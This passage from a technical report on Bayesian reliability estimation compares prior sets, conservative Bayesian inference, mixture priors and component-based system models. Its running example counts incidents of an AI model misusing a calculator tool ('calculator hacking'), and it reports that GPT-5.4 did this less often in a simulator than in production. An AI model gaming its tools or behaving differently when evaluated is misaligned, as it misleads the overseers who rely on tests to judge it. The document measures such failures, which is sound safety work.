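With this set, a window of 20,000 turns without incidents no longer counts as a conflict, and the bounds narrow from 0.5 and 5 to 0.4 and 3.6. Seven incidents still widen them, to 4.3 and 13.6. The method can also reveal inconsistent answers. With the same imaginary result, a lowest strength of 0.1 would require the lowest guess at the failure rate to be negative, so the developer would have to change either the strength or the bounds.

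### Boat-shaped sets

A rectangular set gives wider bounds when the data conflict with the prior, but close agreement does not make them narrower, because the width is the same for any observed rate between yL and yU. Walter and Coolen point out in their work on system reliability that the shape of the set strongly affects how severely the model reacts to a conflict. In a separate paper, they designed a shape that also gives narrower bounds when the data agree closely with the prior.

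The design is easiest to see when each prior is plotted with its imaginary exposure, n0, on the horizontal axis and its imaginary number of failures, n0·y0, on the vertical axis. An update moves every point t to the right and s upwards, so the set keeps its shape. The mean of each distribution is the slope of the line from the origin to its point, so the bounds on the mean are the slopes of the shallowest and steepest lines from the origin to points in the set.

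Now take a long, thin set that points away from the origin. Data that agree with the prior push it further out along its own axis, so the two enclosing lines move closer together. Data that conflict with the prior push it off its axis, and the lines have to spread apart to enclose it, much as a boat looks narrow from the bow and wide from the side. Walter and Coolen work with the beta model and give the set a curved outline. Its edges lie at a distance of

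a(1 − e^(−b(n0 − nL)))

above and below the central axis, where a sets the width and b sets how quickly the set reaches it. The set comes to a point at the lowest strength and ends in a flat stern at the highest. Under close agreement, the points where the lines touch the outline slide towards the stern, and this narrows the bounds further.

In one example, the prior strengths run from 1 to 22 and the prior guesses from 0.32 to 0.68. After five successes in ten trials, the boat-shaped set gives bounds of 0.45 and 0.55, while a rectangular set with the same ranges gives 0.37 and 0.63. After ten successes in ten trials, the boat-shaped set gives 0.63 and 0.95, and the rectangular set gives 0.53 and 0.97.

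Walter and Coolen expect the approach to work for other conjugate models too. In the running example, a boat centred on a rate of 3, with a = 0.94 and b = 5, covers the same ranges as the rectangle, 1 to 5 for the guess and 0.1 to 2 for the strength.

| Data | Rectangle | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents in 20,000 turns | 0.3 to 4.5 | 0.6 to 3.3 |
| 1 incident in 20,000 turns | 1.4 to 5.0 | 2.4 to 5.0 |
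| 7 incidents in 20,000 turns | 4.1 to 25.0 | 5.5 to 24.3 |
| 3 incidents in 100,000 turns | 1.7 to 4.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |

The boat reacts to the seven incidents almost as strongly as the rectangle does, and it gives much tighter bounds when the data match its centre. But this boat lies entirely inside the rectangle, so its bounds are tighter only because it leaves out some of the rectangle's priors. At the lowest strength, for instance, it includes only a prior with a guess of 3. A developer would need a reason to exclude a weak prior with a guess of 1 or 5, and the record of past simulation errors doesn't provide one. Walter and Coolen leave open how an analyst should choose a and b, though they suggest using imaginary data here as well.

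### Weighting two models

In all these sets, a high n0 still keeps the bounds further apart, even when the data agree with the forecast. Walter, Augustin and Coolen separate trust in the forecast from the width of the bounds by running two models. One uses the prior information, and the other is Walley's near-ignorance model with a strength of 1. The analyst takes a weighted average of the two lower bounds and another of the two upper bounds, varies the weight on the informed model from 0 to 1, and reports the lowest and highest results.

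If the forecast enters the informed model as 3.4 failures in 200,000 turns, the bounds after seven incidents in the early window are 4.7 and 40 per 100,000 turns. The bounds in this version always include the observed rate, and here they also include the production rate. After a window without incidents, they are 0 and 5, the same as the near-ignorance model gives alone, so an accurate forecast does not narrow them. The analyst can correct this by requiring a weight of at least one half on the informed model. The bounds after no incidents then tighten to 0.8 and 3.5, but the bounds after seven incidents become 4.7 and 22.6, which again exclude the production rate.

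## Conservative, mixture and hierarchical alternatives

After seven incidents in 20,000 turns, a rectangular set of conjugate priors, the kind Walter and Coolen use, gives posterior means from 4.1 to 25.0 incidents per 100,000 turns. Several other methods also guard against a bad forecast, but they require different inputs from the developer, and their estimates from the same seven incidents differ widely.

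### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only a few statements such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 5", which many safety assessors could defend even though few could defend a particular gamma distribution. Many priors are consistent with these statements, and the assessor reports the result from the one least favourable to the system. Zhao and colleagues argue that a complete prior adds unjustified assumptions, which can seriously affect the conclusion when failures are few.

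In their version, the assessor names a goal for the failure rate, a prior confidence θ that the system meets it, and a lower limit that the rate can't go below. They then ask how confident they can be, after testing, that the rate is below some bound, which is looser than the goal. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on two rates:

worst-case confidence = θ·L(λ1) / [θ·L(λ1) + (1 − θ)·L(λ2)]

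Here L(λ) is the probability of the observed count at rate λ. The proof starts from any prior that fits the beliefs and shows that a prior concentrated on three points would give the same posterior confidence: one at or below the goal, one between the goal and the bound, and one above the bound. Probability on the middle point can only raise that confidence, so the worst prior has none there. The two remaining points are λ1, the rate between the lower limit and the goal at which the data are least probable, and λ2, the rate above the bound at which they are most probable.

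Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to deaths caused by autonomous vehicles. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a company is 90% confident before road testing that it has met its goal of a rate 100 times lower, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation, which ignores prior evidence, requires 275 million miles. If the company is only 10% confident before testing, CBI requires 476 million.

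The method requires far more miles once deaths occur. In one of the study's examples, 43 people have died and the company wants to show a death rate 20% below the human rate. This takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with CBI. According to the study's formula, a single death would raise the requirement in the first example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

Much of this increase comes from the lower limit, which the study sets at one death per 10^15 miles. Without deaths, the data are least probable at the goal, so λ1 equals the goal and the lower limit has no effect. After a death, very low rates make the data least probable, and λ1 can fall to the limit. If the limit were zero, the whole 90% could be placed on a rate of zero, which one death rules out, and the worst-case confidence would be zero after any number of safe miles. With a limit of one death per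 10^12 miles, the requirement after 43 deaths would fall from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion, even though no road test could distinguish the two limits.

For calculator hacking, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the rate is at most 5 per 100,000 turns and certain that it is at least 1. The first belief roughly fits the simulation's past errors. If the early window contained no incidents, CBI would give an upper bound of 8.7 with 95% confidence, which is lower than the rule of three's 15.

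After seven incidents, the worst prior puts 90% probability on a rate of 1 per 100,000 turns and 10% on a rate of 35. The chance of seven incidents is 0.149 at a rate of 35 but only about two in a billion at a rate of 1. The worst-case confidence that the rate is at most 5 therefore falls from 0.9 to about 0.0000001. The smallest bound the developer could claim with 95% confidence is about 188 per 100,000 turns, more than five times the observed rate.

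The figure of 0.0000001 is a lower bound on the posterior confidence, not an estimate of it. The same beliefs also allow a prior with 90% on a rate of 5 and 10% on a rate of 1,000, under which seven incidents would make the developer almost certain that the rate is 5. The stated beliefs therefore allow a posterior confidence almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and CBI reports only the lower bound. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish this from robust Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst reports both bounds and treats a wide gap as a warning. They also stress that the worst-case prior is not what the assessor believes.

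The worst prior also depends on the measure being assessed. In the running example, the prior that minimises confidence in a bound of 5 gives an expected failure rate of 35. Under the same beliefs, a prior that puts the 10% on a rate near 150 gives the highest possible expected rate, about 143. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who finds the worst prior for one measure and reuses it for another will always err towards optimism.

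A developer who isn't certain of a lower limit can state more beliefs instead. Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for any number of intervals, each with a stated probability. They find that once a failure has occurred, the worst-case probability that software will handle its next few demands correctly is zero unless the assessor has stated beliefs about at least three intervals. They argue that zero isn't too pessimistic, even for software that has handled most demands correctly, because beliefs about only two intervals can't support a higher value. In the running example, the developer could assign 10% probability to rates below 1, 80% to rates between 1 and 5, and 10% to rates above 5. The worst-case confidence in a rate of at most 5 would still be about 0.0000001, but it would no longer depend on an uncertain lower limit.

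Salako and Muhammad also measure how much extra testing this caution requires. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor keeps only three interval probabilities from that prior, CBI can require 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The extra testing may be worthwhile for a safety-critical system with strong evidence from its design. After seven incidents, a developer who needs to know how often a chatbot misuses its browser learns little from CBI except that the original belief clearly no longer holds.

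### Robust mixture priors

A developer could instead decide before release what to fall back on if the forecast fails. A robust mixture prior combines the forecast's prior with a much vaguer one, each with a stated weight. Schmidli and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for clinical trials that borrow data from earlier trials. When both components are conjugate, so is the update. Each component changes in the usual way, and the weight on the forecast becomes

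w′ = w·m1 / [w·m1 + (1 − w)·m2]

where w is the original weight, and m1 and m2 are the probabilities that the forecast's prior and the vague prior gave to the observed count. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this formula to show that a severe conflict drives the weight on the vague component towards 1.

In the running example, a mixture prior could put 90% of its weight on the forecast's prior, a gamma distribution with y0 = 1.7 and n0 = 2 (shape 3.4, rate 2), and 10% on a vague gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.02. The vague prior has a mean of 50 and is equivalent to only 2,000 turns of data. The probability of seven incidents is 0.0000022 under the forecast's prior and 0.047 under the vague one. After seven incidents are observed, the weight on the forecast's prior therefore drops to 0.04%, and the posterior has a mean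 of about 36 and a 95% interval from about 16 to 66.

| Incidents in 20,000 turns | Weight on the forecast | Posterior mean per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 96% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 84% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 49% | 10.7 |
| 4 | 13% | 20.1 |
| 7 | 0.04% | 36.4 |

This is close to ideal, because the developer gets nearly the full benefit of an accurate forecast and drops a bad one within a few incidents. The result after seven incidents is much nearer to the production rate of 35.2 than anything in the conjugate set. That comparison favours the mixture a little, because the example's count was chosen to match the production rate, so any method that drops the forecast will give an estimate near that rate. If the true rate were 5, about one window in 50 would contain four or more incidents, and the mixture would then give an estimate of at least 20.

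With three incidents the posterior has two peaks, near 2.5 and 13.6, and its mean of 10.7 lies between them. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, treat strongly separated peaks as a sign that the conflict is unresolved. A developer should then report both peaks, because the mean alone would hide that the forecast might still be right.

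The mixture's main drawback is that its result depends heavily on the vague component. Weru and colleagues varied the vague component's weight, centre, spread and shape in simulated trials with normally distributed outcomes, and found that all four strongly affected error rates. The running example is just as sensitive. In the next table, the weights stay at 90% and 10% and only the second component changes.

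| Second component | Weight on the forecast after 7 incidents | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma with mean 50, worth 2,000 turns | 0.04% | 36.4 |
| Uniform over all failure probabilities | 29% | 30 |
| Gamma with mean 1.7, worth 100,000 turns | 62% | 5.7 |
| Gamma with mean 1.7, worth one turn | 89% | 8.0 |

The last two rows follow the default settings of RBesT, a software package for building these priors. For a gamma prior, the default second component has the same mean as the forecast and a strength equal to one unit of exposure. If the developer measures exposure in units of 100,000 turns, this component, which is meant to be vague, counts for more than all the data in the window. If they measure it in single turns, the component puts nearly all its probability on rates extremely close to zero, so seven incidents are about as improbable under it as under the forecast. RBesT's documentation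 strongly recommends setting the mean by hand, and the developer should set the strength by hand too.

The uniform prior is a standard choice for failure probabilities, but here it leaves the forecast with 29% of the weight after a miss by a factor of 20. It gives every count from 0 to 20,000 the same chance, about 0.00005, which is only 22 times the chance of the observed count under the forecast. After three incidents, the forecast would keep 99.9% of the weight. Statisticians use the name Lindley's paradox for this effect, in which making the alternative vaguer can leave more weight on a bad forecast.

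In a simulated trial in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) gave the vague component a variance of 10^100, and the historical data kept all the weight however badly they disagreed with the new data. They propose choosing the weight and the spread together, because a very wide component works well if it starts with more weight. A developer with a uniform second component would need to put about 1% on the forecast to match the result in the first row. After a window without incidents, the forecast's weight would then rise to 99%. Ratta and colleagues found advantages in such wide components, including that their centre hardly matters, but the developer could no longer read the starting weight as a degree of trust in the simulation.

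### A prior on the prior strength

The rectangular set allows every prior strength from 0.1 to 2 without ranking them. In a hierarchical model, the developer gives the strength a probability distribution and updates it with the data, along with the failure rate. The discount in a power prior scales the strength, so putting a prior on the discount has the same effect.

Suppose the developer considers strengths of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 equally probable and keeps the prior guess at 1.7. Seven incidents are more probable under weaker priors, which spread their probability more widely. The probability of seven incidents is 0.0018 for a strength of 0.1 and 0.0000022 for a strength of 2. After the update, the strength of 0.1 has a probability of 95%. The posterior mean is 23 per 100,000 turns, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 44.

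The conflict therefore leads the model to give the simulation little weight, and the model produces one distribution instead of a range. That distribution depends on the developer being able to say how probable each strength is. If they spread the probability evenly over all values between 0.1 and 2, the posterior mean is about 18. The simulation's record gives little reason to prefer either version, and a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the result depended on the choice. The lowest strength also limits the answer, as it does for the conjugate set, so no distribution over these strengths could give a mean above 23.9.

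Another approach is to pick the strength that makes the data most probable. Shen attributes a version of this to Gravestock and Held. In the running example, it selects a strength of about 0.04, or 4,000 turns, and gives a posterior mean of 29. Since it uses the incidents to choose the prior, the resulting interval does not reflect uncertainty about the strength.

When the forecast is good, the hierarchical model learns very little. After a window without incidents, the probability of the weakest prior moves only from 25% to 27%, and that of the strongest from 25% to 24%. More data would not solve this, as Shen's formula for perfect agreement shows. If the old and new data sets are the same size and the discount a0 starts with a uniform prior, its posterior density approaches, as both sets grow, a curve proportional to

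√(a0/(a0 + 1))

The mean of a0 rises only from 0.5 to about 0.58, even though the old data should get full weight. Shen suggests choosing the prior on a0 by imagining two results, one that matches the old data and one that differs by the largest tolerable amount, and finding the distribution that responds best to both. This resembles using imaginary data to choose the range of strengths in a conjugate set. A single forecast followed by a single count gives little evidence about how reliable forecasts are, so a hierarchical model is more useful when many failure categories share one strength.

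### Density ratio classes

Instead of listing parameters, an analyst can draw two curves and admit every prior whose shape fits between them. For a lower curve l(λ) and an upper curve u(λ), a density ratio class contains every distribution proportional to some function π(λ) with

l(λ) ≤ π(λ) ≤ u(λ)

DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced these classes in 1981. To update the whole class, the analyst multiplies its upper and lower curves by the likelihood to get the bounds of the new class. The size of the class, r, is the area under the upper curve divided by the area under the lower one, so a class with r = 1 contains only one distribution.

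Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use r to detect prior-data conflict. The upper curve is usually more spread out than the lower one, so surprising data fit it better and r grows. If the two curves have the same shape, r never changes, and the class hides a conflict as thoroughly as a single conjugate prior does. For example, if the upper curve is the forecast's gamma prior and the lower one is a tenth of it, r is 10 before and after any data. After seven incidents, the upper probability that the rate is at least 35.2 would be below 10^(−20).

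A better choice for the running example uses the robust mixture as the upper curve and 0.9 times its forecast component as the lower one. The class then contains the forecast's prior alone, the full mixture and everything in between. Its size is the reciprocal of the forecast's weight in the mixture, so it starts at 1.1 and grows to about 2,300 after seven incidents. The means ranged from 1.7 to 6.6 before the window and range from 4.7 to 79 after it. If the window had contained no incidents, the range would have narrowed to between 1.5 and 1.6.

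This class gives tight bounds when the data agree with the forecast and wide ones when they don't. The upper bound of 79 is hard to take seriously, though, because it comes from a prior that combines the forecast with only the part of the vague component above 79, leaving out the rates between the forecast and 79 that best explain the data. The class allows this prior because it includes any shape that fits between the curves, even shapes that no developer would propose.

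Wang and colleagues offer two kinds of conflict check. One applies the ordinary prior predictive test to each curve, rescaled to be a distribution. In the running example, this gives p-values of 0.0000025 for the forecast's prior and 0.051 for the mixture. The other tests whether the whole class conflicts with the data, by calculating the upper probability of a value of r at least as large as the observed one. In the example this probability is 0.054, so at the usual 5% threshold the check would not flag a forecast that missed by a factor of 20. That is reasonable because the class includes priors that allow for high rates, but the developer needs the separate checks to learn that the simulation failed.

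The paper's Poisson example shows how cautious the check of the whole class can be. The five observed counts are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 5, although a Poisson distribution has equal mean and variance. The priors have expected rates between 1 and 2. Using only the mean gives an upper probability of 0.998. Using only the variance, which suggests a rate of 5, moves the posterior bounds apart but still gives an upper probability of 0.164.

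Wang and colleagues' main technical advance is to train neural networks on simulated data, so that analysts can use density ratio classes even when nobody can write down the likelihood, as in the paper's model of how toads move between refuges. This takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary Bayesian analyses, one for each curve. Analysts don't need this method for a Poisson count, but a developer who models failures with a complex simulator might.

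### Comparing the methods

For a single estimate after seven incidents, the robust mixture works best if the developer fixes a sensible vague component before release. When the developer can't justify choosing one vague component over another, the conjugate set is safer because its bounds show the effect of that uncertainty. CBI is better suited to deciding whether a system meets a strict safety limit than to estimating how often it fails.

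| Method | What the developer states | Result after 7 incidents in 20,000 turns | Response to conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate set | Ranges for the prior guess (1 to 5) and strength (0.1 to 2) | Posterior means from 4.1 to 25.0 | Bounds widen | The upper bound depends on the lowest strength |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% confidence in a rate of at most 5, and a lower limit of 1 | Worst-case confidence of 0.0000001 in a rate of at most 5; 95% bound of 188 | Confidence collapses | Reports only the worst case, which depends on the lower limit |
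| Robust mixture prior | Forecast's prior, vague prior and their weights | Mean 36, 95% interval from 16 to 66 | Forecast loses its weight | Depends on the vague prior and the weights |
| Hierarchical prior on strength | Prior guess and a probability for each strength | Mean 23, 95% interval from 8 to 44 | Weak priors gain probability | One forecast says little about the right strength |
| Density ratio class | Lower and upper curves for the prior | Posterior means from 4.7 to 79 | Class grows if the curves differ in shape | Admits implausible priors |

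## System reliability from component lifetimes

The methods so far treat a system as a single unit with one failure rate. Engineers often have no failure data for the whole system, perhaps because it is a prototype, but they know something about its parts. Walter and Coolen use sets of conjugate priors to turn that knowledge into bounds on the probability that the system will still work at a given time.

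### Lifetimes and surviving parts

Walter and Coolen sort the parts, or components, into types. They judge components of the same type exchangeable, so it doesn't matter which of four identical brake pads fails first. They treat different types as independent, so a failed pad says nothing about the hand brake. Each lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, which gives the probability that a component lasts beyond age x as

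e^(−x^β/η)

The scale η is unknown, and a larger η means longer lifetimes. The analyst has to know the shape β in advance, because it describes how the component ages. The hazard is the failure rate among components that have reached a given age. It rises with age if β is above 1, falls if β is below 1 and stays constant if β equals 1.

In a running system, many components have not failed yet. Their lifetimes are right-censored, which means the analyst knows only that each one exceeds the component's present age. Leaving these components out would make lifetimes look too short. With a prior guess y0 for the scale and a prior strength n0, now counted in failures, the posterior guess is

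(n0·y0 + sum of x^β over all components) / (n0 + number of failures)

For a failed component, x is its age at failure, and for a surviving component, x is its current age. Survivors raise the estimated lifetime, but only failures increase the strength. The formula assumes that components are censored for reasons unrelated to failure. If a mechanic removed pads that looked worn and recorded them as survivors, the estimated lifetime would be too long.

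### The survival signature

Walter and Coolen's example is a simplified car brake. A master cylinder activates four wheel cylinders, each of which presses one brake pad assembly. A hand brake acts directly on two of the four pads. The car can brake as long as something presses at least one working pad.

These ten components can be working or failed in 1,024 combinations. Coolen and Coolen-Maturi introduced the survival signature in 2012. It gives the probability that the system works given the number of working components of each type, which reduces the combinations to 100 cases.

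Suppose the master cylinder works, the hand brake has failed, and one wheel cylinder and one pad still work. The car brakes only if both are on the same wheel, so the signature is 1/4. If two wheel cylinders and two pads work, the working pads can be on any of six equally likely pairs of wheels. Only one of those pairs has no working cylinder, so the signature is 5/6.

Write Φ for the signature and l1, …, lK for the numbers of working components of the K types. The probability that the system works at a given time is

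Σ Φ(l1, …, lK) · P(l1 work) · … · P(lK work)

where the sum covers every combination of numbers. The signature depends only on the system's layout, so the analyst calculates it once. New failure data change only the other probabilities.

Those probabilities can be multiplied only if the component types are independent. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* points out that the signature does not require independence, so an analyst who knows how the types depend on each other can use their joint probability instead.

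Walter and Coolen find the lower bound on system reliability by using the lowest prior guess for every component type, and the upper bound by using the highest. No single prior strength always gives the worst case, so they search over the strengths numerically.

### Expected, early and late failures

Walter and Coolen compare three histories of the same car. In each, two wheel cylinders and two pads fail and everything else keeps working.

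- **As expected:** the cylinders fail at times 6 and 7 and the pads at 3 and 4. Observation stops at 8.
- **Early:** the cylinders fail at 1 and 2 and the pads at 0.25 and 0.5. Observation stops at 2.
- **Late:** the cylinders fail at 11 and 12 and the pads at 8 and 9. Observation stops at 12.

The table gives their priors and the posterior ranges from the update formula. Each range covers the mean lifetimes for the lowest and highest expected scale.

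| Component | Shape β | Prior strength | Prior mean lifetime | As expected | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master cylinder | 2.5 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 8 | 5.8 to 9.1 | 5.0 to 8.0 | 7.0 to 10.6 |
| Hand brake | 1.2 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 20 | 2.8 to 25.0 | 2.2 to 21.0 | 3.3 to 28.1 |
| Wheel cylinders | 2 | 1 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 8.3 to 9.8 | 5.0 to 8.5 | 10.4 to 13.3 |
| Brake pads | 1.5 | 1 to 10 | 3 to 4 | 4.2 to 7.2 | 2.3 to 3.7 | 5.8 to 11.8 |

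The range for the wheel cylinders is narrower when failures come as expected and wider when they come early or late, as intended. The range for the pads widens even in the "expected" history, where two pads are still working at time 8, which is surprising for components with a mean lifetime of 3 to 4.

The prior bounds on the probability that the whole brake system survives to time 10 are 0.03% and 6.91%. Walter and Coolen find that the posterior bounds are closest together in the expected history and furthest apart after late failures. After early failures, the posterior bounds stay mostly within the prior bounds.

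Walter and Coolen attribute the weaker response to early failures mainly to the short observation time. By time 2, there is very little evidence of how long the surviving components can last. For example, the master cylinder's range barely changes from its prior.

The conflict is also larger in the late history than in the early one. Both histories have two pad failures, so in each the weight on the prior guess runs from 33% under the weakest priors to 83% under the strongest. As with failure rates, the conflict adds width equal to this difference in weight times the distance between the data and the nearest prior guess. For the pads' scale, that distance is about 3 in the early history and 57 in the late one. Because a scale can't be negative, the data can fall below the lowest guess, 6.1, by at most that amount, but they can exceed the highest guess by any amount.

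This asymmetry depends on measuring reliability by lifetimes. Under the same priors, the expected hazard of a wheel cylinder at age 1 is between 1.9% and 4.9% per unit of time. Early failures widen that range to 2.5–8.5%, while late ones narrow it to 1.2–1.7%. A developer who wants early failures to widen the bounds most should therefore measure reliability by the failure rate, as in the running example.

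### Conflict between component tests and operation

An analyst can also build the priors from component tests, using the test posteriors as priors for the running system. Walter and Coolen note that wide bounds can then reveal a conflict between the tests and operation. For example, the brake pads may have lasted longer on the test bench than they do on the road. A developer who compares evaluations with incidents may find a similar conflict. GPT-5.4, for instance, hacked the calculator less often in the simulator than in production.

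A conflict between the prior and the test data for one component does not always matter for the system. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* applies a related method to the same brake layout, with tests of 5 master cylinders, 10 hand brakes, 15 wheel cylinders and 20 pads. The results conflict with the priors for the master and wheel cylinders over long periods, but the system-level conflict appears over roughly the same period as the conflict for the pads. An analyst with limited time should therefore re-examine the prior for the pads first.

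### Common-cause failures

Contaminated brake fluid could damage the master cylinder and all four wheel cylinders at once. Troffaes and colleagues describe such common-cause failures as a dominant reason systems with backup components fail. Walter and Coolen leave such failures out of the brake example but suggest adding the model that Troffaes and colleagues use.

That model, the alpha-factor model, separates how often a component fails from how many components fail together. Engineers usually have plenty of data on individual failures and very little on joint ones. Let q be the failure rate of one component, and let α1 and α2 be the shares of failure events that disable one or both of two identical components. The rate of double failures is

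q · 2α2 / (α1 + 2α2)

The factor of 2 appears because each double event counts as a failure of both components. Troffaes and colleagues use a set of gamma priors for q and a set of Dirichlet priors for the shares, then combine the bounds.

In their example, which uses fictional but realistic numbers, two power lines supply a group of customers, who lose power only when both lines fail. National statistics suggest that each line fails 0.175 to 0.525 times a year and that 10% to 20% of failure events affect both lines. In 12 years, these lines had 11 failure events, three of which affected both lines. The posterior bounds are 0.54 to 0.58 failures a year for each line and 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year. If the lines failed independently and engineers repaired them immediately, the rate of double failures in the Poisson model would be zero.

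Troffaes and colleagues let the prior strength for the expected share of double failures range from 1 to 4 events, so the bounds on that share can widen when the data conflict with the prior. For the rate q, they fix the prior strength at three years. The bounds on q therefore cannot widen in response to conflict, even though the observed rate of 0.58 is slightly above the highest prior guess.

### What an AI application would have to supply

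To apply these models to an AI system, a developer would have to supply:

- a definite component
- a lifetime that ends in failure
- a stable hazard, or one that changes with age in a known way
- like units, which the developer can judge exchangeable
- independent types of component

For a model that answers separate requests, the natural counterpart of a lifetime is the number of turns until the next incident. The turns since the last incident are a right-censored lifetime. If the hazard is constant (β = 1), the update uses only the total number of turns and the number of incidents, as in the Poisson model, so for a single model, component lifetimes add nothing to the failure rates in the earlier sections. The requests are the similar units, and the developer has to judge whether they are exchangeable.

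The engineering approach offers more when several models work together. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, replace lifetimes with the probability that a component fails on a request. Their components are three AI models that read the same official web page about a chemical and list its hazard statements. A voting rule keeps each statement that a majority reports. If V is the probability that the voting rule itself fails and M the probability that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

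V + (1 − V)·M

Tunctürk and colleagues compute M from a set of priors for each model. With V at 0.1%, the expected failure probability is between 3.6% and 6.2% for the vote and between 0.05% and 3.6% for the best model alone. Voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly improve on the best one. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine chemicals with ten runs each. When they counted each chemical as one test, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped.

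A deployed model's weights don't wear with use as a brake pad does. If the model's failure rate changes, the cause is something else, such as the requests, the tools or an update. The developer therefore can't choose β from knowledge of wear, as an engineer can for a brake pad.

Replacement doesn't carry over to AI systems either. A failed pad stays failed until a mechanic fits a new one, but a chatbot that has just hacked the calculator still answers the next request. Restarting it reloads the same weights with the same flaws. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest treating retraining or tighter controls as the equivalent of a repair. They also warn that evidence about reliability stops being valid when the model, its data or its tools change, so the repaired system needs new tests.

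Copies of a model are a poor substitute for separate units of the same type. Four brake pads provide four lifetimes to learn from, but four servers running the same weights mostly provide more turns from one component. Developers also cannot assume that copies fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found that when at least one of two copies failed a task, both failed 90% of the time. Assigning one copy to write and the other to review does not make them independent types.

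An agent working through a long task comes closer to having a lifetime, since it starts fresh and an error at some step can ruin the run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) analyses agents this way, recording the step at which each one first makes a "claim", which ends its run, and censoring runs that reach step 20 without one. The shape of the hazard is still hard to establish. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task, even when they appear to show a falling one. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. An analyst who fixed β from such a curve would be assuming the hazard's shape, which in the brake example comes from engineering knowledge.

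## Failures that depend on context, updates and one another

The gamma and beta updates use only the number of incidents and the exposure. This is sound if turns are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But in a deployed AI system, users change what they ask for, developers change the model and its instructions, and one failure can make another more likely. Each breaks exchangeability in a different way and needs a different correction.

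### When usage shifts

The overall failure rate is an average over types of use. If context k makes up a share w_k of turns and has failure rate λ_k, then

λ = w1·λ1 + w2·λ2 + …

Software engineers call this distribution of use the operational profile. When the profile changes, so does the overall failure rate, even if the system stays the same.

Suppose calculator hacking occurs once per 100,000 turns in ordinary chat and 35 times per 100,000 in conversations that involve calculation. If calculation makes up 2% of turns, the overall rate per 100,000 is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 35 = 1.68, close to the running example's forecast. If a new school term raises that share to 12%, the overall rate roughly triples to 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 35 = 5.08, even though the rate in each kind of conversation hasn't changed.

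A developer who tracks only the total would probably conclude that the forecast was wrong. At the new rate, a window of 100,000 turns has a 40% chance of containing six or more incidents, enough to count as a conflict under the prior predictive test. Sorting the incidents by context would correct the mistake. Of six incidents, one might come from 88,000 ordinary turns and five from 12,000 calculation turns, close to the 0.9 and 4.2 expected from the two rates.

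The developer can address this by treating turns as exchangeable only within a context, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. Each context gets its own prior and its own count, and the developer weights the results by the operational profile. This leaves less data for each estimate. A developer who sees no incidents in 12,000 calculation turns can only put a 95% upper limit of 25 per 100,000 on the rate in that context. Uncertainty about usage also makes the overall estimate less precise. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, knowing only that calculation would make up between 2% and 12% of turns would leave the overall rate between 1.7 and 5.1 per 100,000. The developer could narrow that range by counting calculation turns, but not by observing more incidents.

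A change in usage can't explain all of the prediction error in the running example. At these two rates, the system would produce 35 incidents per 100,000 turns only if all of the traffic were calculation.

### A hierarchical model for language models

Estimates for contexts with little data can draw on data from similar contexts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with sets of priors in their model, HIP-LLM, which they present in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. The model divides use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python tasks.

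In HIP-LLM, each subdomain has its own success probability θ, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The prior for θ is a beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν, which correspond to y0 and n0. All subdomains in a domain share the same μ and ν, so results in one affect the estimates for the others. The higher ν is, the closer together the estimates stay and the less each depends on its own data. The model treats different domains as independent, so failures in coding don't change the estimate for law.

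The analyst doesn't know μ or ν, so these get priors too:

μ ~ Beta(a, b) and ν ~ Gamma(c, d)

Here a/(a + b) is the expected success probability and c/d is the expected strength. The imprecision comes from this top level, where a, b, c and d each range over an interval. Every combination gives a posterior, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest results. A domain's success probability is the average over its subdomains, weighted by the operational profile, and the whole model's is a weighted average over domains.

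Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an assessor who expects a success probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. They translate this into a from 8 to 18, b from 2 to 4, c from 3 to 10, and d = 0.1. But a rectangular set includes every combination of values in its ranges, so this one includes a = 8 with b = 4. That pair gives an expected success probability of 0.67, a belief the assessor never expressed.

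The experiments use four public sets of test questions on coding and reasoning. Each set's weight is proportional to its size, so the two reading tests make up 85% of the assumed use.

| Test | Share of use | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
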